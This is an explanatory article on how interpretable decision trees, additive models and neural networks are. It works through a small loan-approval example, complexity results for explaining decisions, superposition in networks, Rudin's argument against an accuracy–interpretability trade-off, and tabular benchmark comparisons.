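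In four published trees from that family of software, between 55% and 75% of the paths had at least one redundant condition. These trees have only five to nine paths each, so the percentages are based on little data. The larger experiments used two programs that learn trees from data. On average, 32.1% of paths had redundant conditions in trees from Interpretable AI, a tool meant to produce readable trees, and 46.9% in trees from an older program called ITI. The results varied widely between datasets. A tree for lending data had redundant conditions on 73% of its 23 paths, while a tree for recognising handwritten digits had none on its 61 paths. All 24 example trees that the paper lists from textbooks and surveys had at least one path with a redundant condition.

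The excess is usually modest in small trees. On the redundant paths of the lending tree, about a quarter of the features were unnecessary on average. The excess can be much larger in deep trees. One path in a tree for thyroid data had 40 conditions, although five or six features were enough to determine the output.

### One rule, many trees

The order of the questions is partly arbitrary, and it affects which reasons people see. In the loan tree, x2 and x3 tied for the second question. If the program had chosen x3, the lender's rule would have been the same, but applicant (1,0,1) would have been approved after two questions, about income and savings, and the missed payment would not have appeared among the reasons.

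McTavish, Boner and colleagues, including Rudin, measured how often different trees represent the same rule in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025). They collected all the small trees that fit a dataset nearly as well as the best one. For the task of predicting rearrest within two years, using records of 6,907 people released from prison, they found about 12,800 such trees but only about 2,100 different rules. Some common measures of feature importance can also rank two features differently in two trees that always make the same predictions.

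It can even determine whether the tree can reach a decision. Suppose the lender has lost an applicant's payment record but knows she has a steady income and savings. The original loan tree cannot get past its second question, even though the answer could not change the outcome.

McTavish and colleagues solve this by rewriting the tree as an unordered list of alternatives. The loan rule then approves applicants who have income and no missed payments, *or* income and savings, *or* no missed payments and savings. Each alternative is a minimal sufficient reason. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, reply that the rewriting method can take exponential time on some trees, and they give faster algorithms for the same tasks. McTavish and colleagues expect their method to be efficient for trees with few end points, which are also the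 trees people are most likely to want to read.

### Removing the redundant conditions

A simple procedure from Izza and colleagues shortens a path. It starts with all the features on the path and tries to drop them one at a time. After dropping a feature, it searches the tree for any end point that is now reachable and has a different output. If it finds one, it puts the feature back.

For applicant (1,0,1), the program first drops the income condition. An applicant with no income and a missed payment would be refused, so the program restores that condition. It then drops the missed payment. With income and savings fixed, the applicant is approved whether or not they missed a payment, so the program leaves that condition out. Finally, it drops savings, finds that a refusal is possible, and restores savings. The remaining conditions are income and savings.

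The procedure runs in polynomial time, with the work growing roughly in proportion to the number of points in the tree multiplied by the number of features. For the trees from Interpretable AI, removing the redundancy took at most 0.4 seconds per tree. The result is always minimal, but dropping features in a different order could give a shorter reason. Finding the shortest one is NP-hard.

Minimal reasons can also mislead by giving too narrow a range of values. Izza and colleagues discuss a tree that predicts reoffending, in which one shortened path requires two or three prior offences and an age of at most 25. At that age, any number of prior offences from two upwards gives the same prediction, but the tree handles higher numbers on a different path. Someone who reads only the shortened path might therefore wrongly conclude that a fourth offence would change the prediction. The procedure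 removes whole features but does not widen the range of values for those it keeps.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable, if interpretable means having short explanations. Their conclusion depends mostly on that definition. If a model is interpretable when a person can follow its workings, the loan tree qualifies, even though its paths are longer than necessary. A lender can also shorten the paths quickly and exactly, because the whole rule is open to inspection. Izza and colleagues end close to this view, suggesting that trees can be called interpretable because rigorous explanations of them can be computed efficiently. A lender should therefore shorten a path before putting it in a letter.

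### Trees that are hard to read

Even with shorter paths, a whole tree can be too large to review, which was Lipton's concern. One tree that Izza and colleagues tested, for data on fatal road accidents, has 9,969 points and paths up to 60 questions long. Upadhya and Cohen cite evidence that how well people understand a tree depends heavily on the length of its paths and its number of end points. They add that a tree is harder to follow when the same feature appears repeatedly. For example, if risk is high for the young and the old but low in between, an ordinary tree needs at least two questions about age, and a reader has to combine questions from different levels to see the pattern.

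Upadhya and Cohen's remedy lets each question use a curve over one feature, which the reader can view as a graph. On a small artificial dataset, an ordinary tree needed six questions and theirs needed two. Their tree is smaller, but each question takes more effort to understand. Other methods base a question on a weighted sum of many features, and Upadhya and Cohen consider those trees difficult to interpret on most datasets.

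Developers also combine trees into a random forest, which trains many trees, often hundreds, on random variations of the data and takes a vote. McTavish and colleagues note that such ensembles are often the most accurate models for data in tables. The loan rule can be written as a vote between three trees with one question each. For applicant (1,0,1), the trees for income and savings vote to approve and the tree for missed payments votes to refuse. No single path explains the approval, because it depends on the count of votes. With three trees, anyone can see how the vote works, and this version is arguably easier to read than the single tree. With 300 trees of six levels each, one decision involves 300 paths and up to 1,800 conditions. Each path still shows accurately how its own tree voted, but nobody could read them all and work out which facts about the applicant settled the vote.

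Finally, a path is only as meaningful as its features. A tree that classifies photographs by single pixels might have a path where pixel 2,041 is darker than 0.37 and pixel 9,816 is brighter than 0.52. A reader could check every comparison and still not know whether the tree was responding to a face or a watermark. Tables of data can have the same problem if developers transform the features before training. Bearth and colleagues adjusted their data on jobseekers to remove its statistical link with sensitive attributes, so the tree's thresholds no longer referred to ordinary quantities. They had to translate the thresholds back into the original features before anyone could read the rule.

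### A faithful path can follow a bad rule

The shortened tic-tac-toe path is faithful and minimal, but it is wrong about the game. X needs three squares in a row to win, and the path checks only the two right-hand corners. The tree never tests the square between them, so it cannot detect whether X has completed the column. It classifies 83% of games correctly because its rule often coincides with a win. A reader can spot the mistake only by knowing the rules of tic-tac-toe independently of the tree.

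The asthma rule from the pneumonia project was also easy to read, and acting on it would have been dangerous. Unfairness can also be hard to spot in a readable path. Bearth and colleagues point out that removing a sensitive attribute such as gender from a model may not help if the remaining features correlate with it. A path without gender could still lead to systematically different decisions for men and women.

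The loan tree reproduces the lender's past decisions perfectly, with an impurity of 0 at every end point. This doesn't show whether people with two of the three features repay their loans. The lender would need repayment records to find out, and it has none for the applicants it refused.

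## Why is a neural network harder to read?

A small neural network can apply the same loan rule as the tree, which approves anyone with at least two of a steady income (x1), no missed payments (x2) and savings (x3). The one below has two hidden units, which are neurons between the input and the output:

h1 = max(0, 2·x1 + x2 − x3)

h2 = max(0, −x1 + x2 + 3·x3)

approve if 9·h1 + 6·h2 is at least 20

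Each hidden unit multiplies the features by its weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with 0. Such units are called rectified linear units, or ReLUs, and many real networks use them. For applicant (1,0,1), h1 is 2 − 1 = 1 and h2 is −1 + 3 = 2. The score is 9 + 12 = 21, so the network approves the loan.

| Applicant (x1, x2, x3) | h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
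| (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
| (0,0,1) | 0 | 3 | 18 | Refuse |
| (0,1,0) | 1 | 1 | 15 | Refuse |
| (1,0,0) | 2 | 0 | 18 | Refuse |
| (0,1,1) | 0 | 4 | 24 | Approve |
| (1,0,1) | 1 | 2 | 21 | Approve |
| (1,1,0) | 3 | 0 | 27 | Approve |
| (1,1,1) | 2 | 3 | 36 | Approve |

The network agrees with the tree on all eight kinds of applicant, so no test of their decisions could tell the two models apart. But while each question in the tree is about one condition, such as whether the applicant has savings, neither hidden unit in the network corresponds to a condition like that. For example, h1 is 1 for both applicants (0,1,0) and (1,0,1), who differ on all three features.

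The second unit seems easier to label, because h2 is at least 2 exactly when the applicant has savings. A reader might reasonably call it the savings unit, but that label would leave out the payment record, which also affects h2 and can decide the outcome. Applicants (0,0,1) and (0,1,1) both have savings, and h1 is 0 for both. The network refuses the first and approves the second only because a clean payment record raises h2 from 3 to 4.

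The negative weights are misleading too. Savings have a weight of −1 in h1 and income has a weight of −1 in h2, but neither ever counts against an applicant. Gaining savings raises the score by 3, 9 or 18 points, depending on the other two features, and gaining a steady income raises it by 3, 12 or 18. The positive weight in one unit outweighs the negative weight in the other.

Without the two max steps, the score would be 12·x1 + 15·x2 + 9·x3. Any two of these weights add up to at least 21 and none exceeds 15, so this sum, with the same threshold of 20, also gives the right decision every time. The hidden units are therefore unnecessary for this rule, but that isn't obvious from a glance at the weights. In larger networks the max steps usually do affect decisions, so they can't be removed to simplify the calculation.

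A clerk could write out the network's arithmetic for an applicant. The record would be as faithful as a path through the tree, but less useful as an explanation. A path may skip some features, and its conditions are always a sufficient reason, meaning that they fix the decision whatever the other features are. The network's arithmetic always uses all three features, so it takes more work to find out which of them were enough to fix the decision.

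### What changes with size

The loan network has nine numbers, including the threshold, while a large commercial network has billions. Large networks also tend to use *distributed representations*, encoding a piece of information as a pattern across many units. The loan network does this on a tiny scale, since both units carry information about missed payments. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) attributes the poor interpretability of deep networks to their dense interconnection. Many features interact at once, and separating their effects takes a great deal of computation.

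A single unit may also respond to several unrelated things, in which case researchers call it polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, code and proper names, depending on the context. Someone who had seen it respond only to city names could easily mislabel it.

One possible cause is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units. Two units can store three concepts if each concept is a different direction on a plane, 120 degrees apart:

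A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only one concept is present, the values of the two units show which one it is. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel out and the units have the same values as when none is present. The scheme therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together and the network can tolerate some interference.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes that researchers have produced superposition in toy networks, so it does happen in some cases. Seet and colleagues call it an expected consequence of training highly connected networks. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis that polysemantic neurons alone cannot establish.

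The caution seems justified, because neurons can be polysemantic even when a network has enough of them to give each concept its own. Suppose a network represents two concepts, a and b, with two neurons. If one neuron holds a + b and the other holds a − b, both respond to both concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this kind of rotation and says that nobody has measured how much each cause of polysemanticity contributes in a trained model. Whatever the cause, reading a network one neuron at a time is unreliable, so tools that trace a network's internal steps often look for patterns across neurons instead.

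Trying every input, as the table above does, avoids having to read the internals, but each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of cases, from 8 with three features to about a billion with 30. Trying them all would be just as slow for a tree, but a tree's structure often makes this unnecessary.

### Four questions about a decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) made this difference precise in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They count one type of model as more interpretable than another if answering questions about its decisions takes less computation. They compared decision trees, single-layer perceptrons and multilayer perceptrons. Their results for trees also cover a slightly more general kind of diagram, in which branches can rejoin. A single-layer perceptron compares a weighted sum of the features, such as the simplified loan score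 12·x1 + 15·x2 + 9·x3, with a threshold. A multilayer perceptron, like the full loan network, has hidden units.

They asked four questions, which the loan rule can illustrate:

- *What is the smallest change that would flip the decision?* For the refused applicant (1,0,0), it is one feature, since gaining savings would be enough.
- *What is the smallest sufficient reason?* For the same refusal, it has two features, the missed payment and the lack of savings.
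- *Is a proposed reason really sufficient?* If a lender claims that income and savings were enough for (1,0,1), someone may want to check.
- *How many cases does the model accept, given certain facts?* Of the four kinds of applicant with a steady income, it accepts three.

For the formal versions, let M be a model that outputs 0 or 1 for any list of n yes-or-no features, and let x be one applicant's list. The distance d(x, y) is the number of features on which the lists x and y differ.

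- **Smallest change:** given M, x and a number k, is there a y such that d(x, y) ≤ k and M(y) ≠ M(x)?
- **Smallest sufficient reason:** given M, x and k, is there a sufficient reason for M(x) with at most k features?
- **Checking a reason:** given M, x and a set of features S, does M(y) = M(x) for every y that agrees with x on S?
- **Counting:** given M and fixed values for some of the features, how many ways of filling in the others give an output of 1?

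The number k turns the first two into yes-or-no questions, which are easier to classify. Trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on then gives the smallest size.

| Question | Decision trees | Single-layer perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
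| Counting | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

*Polynomial* means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. Computer scientists generally treat problems that can be solved in polynomial time as manageable.

A problem is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For the smallest change, the evidence is an altered application, which anyone can check by running it through the model and counting the alterations. Finding that application may be much harder. The *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time method for one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such method exists, and the comparison between models depends on this and similar beliefs.

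*coNP* is like NP, except that the "no" answers are the ones with evidence a computer can check quickly. *Σ₂ᵖ* (read "sigma-two-p") contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could solve any NP problem in a single step. Finding the smallest reason for a network's decision belongs here because a program has to search through many possible sets of features, and testing even one of those sets is coNP-complete. *#P* ("sharp-P") contains problems that ask how many solutions there are, and researchers widely believe its hardest problems are harder than anything in Σ₂ᵖ.

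Every question is harder for multilayer networks than for trees. Exact counting is as hard for perceptrons as for multilayer networks, but Barceló and colleagues show that a fast algorithm can get close to the right count for a perceptron, which is probably impossible for multilayer networks in general. Neither trees nor perceptrons are easier on every question, because finding the smallest reason is easier for perceptrons and counting is easier for trees.

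### Checking a proposed reason

The third question matters most to people who receive explanations. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that her income and savings were enough for approval, regardless of her payment record. The lender has already chosen the reason, and the applicant only wants to know whether it is true.

With a tree, a program checks whether any end point with a different decision is still reachable, just as it does when it shortens a path. This takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

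A perceptron is also easy to check, because each feature adds the same amount to the score regardless of the other features' values. The program keeps the features in the proposed reason fixed and sets every other feature to its least favourable value. In the simplified loan score, income and savings add 12 + 9 = 21. The worst payment record adds nothing, and 21 is still above the threshold, so income and savings are a sufficient reason.

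That method fails for multilayer networks in general, because the least favourable value of one feature can depend on the values of the others. For the loan network, the program can score both possible applicants, who get 21 and 36. If there were 30 features and the proposed reason named five, it might have to score more than 33 million applicants.

A cleverer method might avoid most of that work on a particular network, but Barceló and colleagues give strong grounds for thinking that no method is fast on every network. Their proof uses the fact that ReLU units can imitate logic:

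NOT x = max(0, 1 − x)

x AND y = max(0, x + y − 1)

OR can be built from these two, so a program can quickly turn any logical formula into a network that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. To find out whether the formula is true in every possible case, someone can first run the network with every input set to 0. If the output is 0, the formula is false in that case and the answer is no. If the output is 1, they check whether the empty set is a sufficient reason for it, which means that the output stays 1 whatever the inputs are. A fast way to check reasons for networks would therefore be a fast way to recognise formulas that are always true, and that problem is known to be coNP-complete.

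If a lender claims that income and savings are sufficient for approval, one applicant who has both but is refused by the model disproves the claim, and anyone who can run the model can quickly confirm the refusal. Proving such a claim true is harder, because a thousand applicants who fit the lender's explanation make it more credible but an applicant nobody tried could still be an exception.

### Finding the smallest reason

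Dropping conditions one at a time does not always give the smallest sufficient reason, even for a decision tree. The number of possible sets of conditions grows exponentially with the number of features, and Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest reason is NP-complete for ordinary decision trees.

Perceptrons avoid this difficulty because a program can rank their features by how much each supports the decision. For applicant (1,1,1), the simplified loan score gives 15 for the payment record, 12 for income and 9 for savings. The payment record alone is not enough, but adding income brings the total to 27, so the smallest reason has two features. Swapping a higher-ranked feature for a lower-ranked one never helps, so the program doesn't need to try other combinations.

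Even simply dropping one feature at a time takes a lot of computation for a neural network, because every step requires a coNP-complete check.

### Worst cases and real networks

These results describe the hardest networks of each size, so a particular trained network may be much easier to understand. The loan network, for example, is a multilayer perceptron, but eight short calculations are enough to learn everything about its decisions. The results apply to models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, although some later work extends them to numerical features.

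They also don't measure human understanding, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. A computer could quickly find the smallest reason for a decision by a perceptron with 10,000 weights, but a person would learn very little from reading those weights.

The comparison also measures work relative to the size of the model, which can understate the work a tree requires. For example, a rule might approve anyone with at least 16 of 31 favourable features. A perceptron can express this rule with 31 equal weights and a threshold. In a tree, no path can end before it has found either 16 favourable or 16 unfavourable features, so every path has at least 16 questions and the tree has at least 65,536 end points. A program can check a reason in time proportional to the size of the tree, but this tree is far larger than the perceptron.

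Experiments give a better idea of how much computation this takes in practice. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) computed sufficient reasons for image classifiers using a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no permitted change to an input alters the network's answer. Each pixel could vary only within a limited range, a weaker requirement than the definition above. A pixel stayed in the explanation unless the verifier could prove within 60 seconds that the answer would not change if that pixel varied along with those already left out.

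The largest network tested had about 230,000 ReLU units, which is tiny compared with a modern language model. Explaining the classification of one handwritten digit took about four hours, and a small colour photograph took about seven. The explanations for digits contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average. The verifier found no change that would justify keeping any of those pixels, so many may have been included only because it ran out of time.

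De Palma and colleagues then tried a looser definition that lists unresolved pixels separately and lets them vary in later checks. This cut the average time for a digit to about 74 minutes, and the verifier found answer-changing examples for an average of 207 pixels, leaving 249 unresolved. These averages come from only three images per type of picture, but they suggest that the difficulty in the worst-case results also arises in practice. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) says that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

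A network's structure can make the task easier. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs, so features cannot interact. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) report that for these models, the number of calls to a verifier needed to find the smallest reason grows at most in proportion to the number of features. They prove that the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again if each small network may combine even a limited number of features, though they recover some of the speed when the groups of interacting features overlap very little. The difficulty therefore seems to come more from interactions between features than from the use of neural networks.

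Deeper networks may also be harder to read. The results in the table hold even for networks with only a few layers, so they don't show whether depth matters. Using a finer classification, Barceló and colleagues show that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6, given a further unproven assumption and limits on the precision of the weights.

### Single decisions and whole models

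All four questions concern a decision about one case, or about cases with certain facts in common. A regulator may instead want to know about the whole model, such as which features it ever uses. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines a global sufficient reason as a set of features that is a sufficient reason for every possible input. For the loan rule, this set must contain all three features, because each decides the outcome for some applicants.

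It might seem that explaining every decision must be harder than explaining one. For perceptrons it is, but for trees and multilayer networks it is easier:

| Model | Smallest reason for one decision | Smallest reason for the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| Single-layer perceptrons | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

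A single decision can have an exponential number of minimal reasons, and any of them could be the shortest. But Bassan and colleagues prove that a whole model has exactly one minimal global reason, as long as its output varies. A program can therefore drop features one at a time, in any order, and always reach the same set. For a neural network, each step still requires a difficult check.

The same work considers whether a feature such as gender ever changes a model's decisions, which an anti-discrimination regulator might want to know. A program can answer this in polynomial time for a tree, but the problem is coNP-complete for a network. Finding two applicants who differ only in gender and get different decisions would prove that gender matters, but a search that finds no such pair may have missed one.

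A global reason identifies the features that matter in at least one case, but not how they matter. It may also include nearly every feature, since one unusual case is enough to keep a feature in the set. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, therefore study a looser version, which requires only that fixing the chosen features preserves the decision with a certain average probability. If all eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common, fixing income and payment record preserves the decision 75% of the time on average, because savings decide the outcome only when those two features disagree.

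If the probabilities are calculated from a fixed dataset, a program can find a minimal global reason of this kind in polynomial time for any model that runs quickly, including a neural network. The equivalent task for a single decision remains NP-hard. But the guarantee covers only the cases in the dataset. If nearly every smile in the dataset came with a watermark, the program could return a set of features that leaves out either the watermark or the mouth, and either set might meet the required probability.

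## Why not use readable models for everything?

A program can check a tree's reasons quickly, but people still use neural networks for decisions that others are likely to question, and they usually justify this by pointing to accuracy. Many researchers assume that more accurate models are harder to read, an assumption Rudin calls a myth. Her claim mainly concerns tables of data whose features already mean something, such as age or number of past offences. She argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data once an analyst has prepared it properly.

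### The case against a trade-off

Rudin criticises a diagram from DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. The diagram isn't based on data, and its axes have no units. She also thinks real comparisons can be unfair, such as one between a 1984 decision tree algorithm and a 2018 neural network. Reviewers often reject papers that report little or no improvement, so researchers have an incentive to tune their own method carefully and competing methods badly.

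Her own experience suggests the opposite. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy records that included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the results, because this exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it had been produced. The most accurate models they found used only a few meaningful features.

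In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO asked contest entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the contest's data. Her own team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize.

### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Rudin's best-known example is a comparison with COMPAS, the secret tool that US courts use to predict rearrest. A program called CORELS searched records from Broward County, Florida, and produced a list of rules. The list predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if the person:

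- is male and aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, COMPAS and this list wrongly flag about the same share of the people in the Broward County data who are not rearrested, and miss about the same share of those who are.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

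share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a fourth rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard problem in general, but CORELS solved it for this dataset in under a minute.

Anyone can read the list and object to it. For example, it flags a 19-year-old man with no record. It also flags a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences but not a 20-year-old woman with the same record, which looks like an accident of the data. The list needs only three facts about a person, while COMPAS needs more than 130. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of three-entry forms.

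The comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks than it may appear, because COMPAS is not a learned model. Experts designed it, and Rudin says it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The result suggests that courts don't need a secret formula, but not that simple rules can match a complex learned model. Rudin bases that second claim on other studies of rearrest, in which standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones were about equally accurate. CORELS may also have had an advantage over COMPAS in Broward County, because it learned its list from that county's records, while courts across the country use COMPAS.

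Finally, similar error rates don't mean either model is good. Rearrest may depend mostly on things the records leave out, in which case even the best possible model would make many mistakes.

### Why a simple model may be among the best

Rudin offers a general reason to expect accurate simple models. She calls the set of models that predict nearly as well as the best one the *Rashomon set*, a name that comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If f* is the most accurate model available and ε is a small margin, the set contains every model f for which

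error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε

Her argument starts from the fact that data are finite. With 1,000 test cases, a measured accuracy of 70% is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, so the data may not show which of two similar models is better. Many models that disagree about individual cases can therefore fit the data about equally well. If this set of models is large and varied, simpler functions could probably approximate some of them closely, and some of those functions would then fit the data about as well too.

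As evidence, Rudin notes that very different algorithms often get similar scores on the same data. McTavish and colleagues counted about 2,100 different rules for predicting rearrest, each nearly as accurate as the best small tree, which also fits the argument. But they compared small trees only with other small trees, so their count doesn't show that any small tree is as accurate as the best black box.

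Rudin presents this as a theory and says only that a large set of models "probably" contains a simple one. Even a set of millions could contain only complicated models. Finding a simple model, if one exists, takes computation and often an expert who knows which features to construct. She thinks this effort is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions but acknowledges that many organisations have no one trained to do it.

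### Where small trees fail

Her argument is harder to apply to images, sound and language, where a single raw feature means very little. If a photographer moves the camera slightly, almost every pixel may change although the picture still shows the same horse. The value of one pixel is therefore a poor basis for a decision. Seet and colleagues note that the columns of a table can be rearranged without losing information, whereas the order of pixels or words matters. Neural networks can combine neighbouring pixels into edges and shapes, but an ordinary decision tree tests only one feature at a time.

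Rudin accepts that deep learning is much more accurate for images, and proposes making the networks more readable. She describes one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training pictures. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known examples. These comparisons are part of the network's computation. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on. But the network learns its own measure of similarity, so a reader can see which parts it matched but not why it counted them as similar.

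Trees can also fail when every feature is meaningful. Suppose a tree must predict whether an odd number of n switches are on. Flipping any switch changes the answer, so every path must test all n switches. The tree therefore needs 2ⁿ end points, which is 8 for three switches and 1,048,576 for 20. If a path leaves out even one switch, exactly half the cases that follow it are odd, so a tree that tests at most 19 of the 20 switches on each path would be right half the time, no better than guessing.

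A small network can do the same task by counting the switches that are on. If s is that count, the network calculates

output = max(0, s) − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2) − 2·max(0, s − 3) + …

and stops after n terms. The output is 1 when s is odd and 0 when it is even. For example, when s = 3 it is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and when s = 4 it is 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0. For 20 switches, this takes 20 hidden units and 440 numbers.

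The example shows what a network can represent, but training might not find those weights. The difficulty is also more with trees than with readability, since the rule "count the switches and check whether the total is odd" is easy to understand. Real tables of data probably contain few rules like this one. Still, the example shows that an accurate model can exist even when no small tree is nearly as accurate.

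### Additive models

Additive models are a readable alternative to trees. They calculate a score by adding a separate contribution from each feature:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β is a constant and each f is a curve that the program learns from the data. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Other curves can show a risk that is high for both the young and the old. Upadhya and Cohen explain that developers can build the curves from smooth functions, trees or neural networks, and that a reader can plot each curve separately. To explain a person's score, a reader finds the height of each curve at that person's values and adds up the heights.

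A basic additive model cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose a lender approves people who have either a steady income or savings, but not both. To reproduce this rule, the model would have to score both approved groups, f₁(1) + f₂(0) and f₁(0) + f₂(1), above a threshold and both refused groups, f₁(0) + f₂(0) and f₁(1) + f₂(1), below it. No choice of curves can do this, because the two approved scores add up to the same total as the two refused scores.

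Developers can let a readable model capture interactions between features by adding terms for pairs of features, as Caruana and colleagues did in their pneumonia model. Upadhya and Cohen note that a heat map can display each pair. But 46 features have 1,035 possible pairs and 15,180 possible groups of three, so developers usually include only a few pairs. Pair terms also make it harder to check whether a proposed reason is sufficient, because the effect of one feature can then depend on the value of another.

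### How large the gap is on tables of data

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a benchmark that tests many kinds of model on the same tables. They examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks and met their quality standards. Their 16 original models included the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model that can also use pair terms, but no standalone decision tree.

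They also tested boosted trees. *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) explains that a boosting program adds trees one at a time and trains each to correct the errors of the trees before it. The result is hard to read for the same reason a random forest is.

The benchmark ranks models by Elo, a rating system based on head-to-head comparisons. Its developers gave a random forest with default settings a rating of 1,000. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it about 91% of the time. Because Elo measures how often a model wins and not by how much, the benchmark also reports an error gap. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines this as the percentage by which the best model's error on a dataset is lower than the given model's, averaged over all datasets.

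The table shows results from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 31 October 2026). Classification means predicting a category, and regression means predicting a number.

| Model | Type | Elo, classification | Error gap | Elo, regression | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | Pretrained network | 1,929 | 4.1% | 2,269 | 1.0% |
| RealMLP | Network trained on each dataset | 1,464 | 17.7% | 1,670 | 7.4% |
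| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 19.0% | 1,521 | 10.2% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1,302 | 22.1% | 1,150 | 16.4% |
| Linear | Linear model | 1,070 | 32.1% | 435 | 38.7% |

On classification, the EBM is fairly close to boosted trees, which should beat it about 64% of the time. It also scores higher than a tuned random forest, at 1,185, although a forest is much harder to read. On regression, boosted trees should beat the EBM about 89% of the time. But there are only 13 regression datasets, and the uncertainty range for the EBM's rating extends almost 190 points below the figure in the table.

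The largest gap is between the EBM and pretrained networks. Developers train such a network on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. The network then takes labelled rows from a new table as part of its input and predicts the missing labels without further training. It is especially hard to read because it never produces a separate rule for the new table that someone could inspect.

A gap between models can sound larger than it is when given as a percentage of error. Suppose the best model for a dataset has an AUC of 0.900, so it misorders 10 of every 100 pairs of positive and negative cases. At the average gaps for classification, LimiX-2 would misorder about 10.4 pairs, CatBoost 12.3 and the EBM 12.8. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports a similar difference, with an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model, and describes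 it as a real loss of accuracy.

Some readable networks may narrow the gap. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network for tabular data that is designed to be interpretable. The network matched XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, on two datasets and scored slightly lower on three others. In its review of the debate, *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that carefully tuned interpretable models can rival black boxes in some settings, and that accuracy does not always rise as interpretability falls.

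Rudin's claim that there is often no significant difference holds up fairly well when the EBM is compared with boosted trees on classification. It looks weaker when the comparison is with pretrained networks, which appeared after she made it. But the benchmark doesn't fully test her argument, because it gives every model the same fixed data. In the New York project, most of the improvement came from reading a model and then correcting the data. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not construct new features for each dataset and that doing so could change the ranking. They also chose datasets for which a random split is appropriate, so the scores don't show how well a model would perform if conditions changed.

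Any loss of accuracy from using a readable model therefore has to be measured for each task. Rudin suggests that the law could require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A hospital could then decide whether two or three fewer misordered pairs in every 100 justify using a model its doctors can't read.

### Turning a trained network into rules

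Developers can also train a network and then convert it into a readable form. In *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025) used networks whose units behave roughly like logical AND and OR. Before conversion, these networks scored best on 7 of 10 datasets in a comparison with standard methods. Conversion tends to reduce performance because the usual procedure rounds the weights.

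In one example from Baugh and colleagues, a unit switches on if two important conditions hold along with at least two of three less important ones. If the program rounds the smaller weights up, the rule requires all five conditions, and if it rounds them down to zero, the rule requires only the two important ones. Baugh and colleagues instead split the unit into three rules, one for each pair of less important conditions, which together reproduce its behaviour exactly. This preserves more of the network's performance but gives people more rules to read.

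Conversion is especially useful for systems that act, because developers may be able to prove how the resulting rules will behave. In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, a method that trains a decision tree to imitate a network's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A tree trained only on recorded examples of the network's actions can make a small mistake and end up in a situation the network never encountered. VIPER therefore lets the tree act, records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reaches, and gives most weight to those where a wrong action would have serious consequences.

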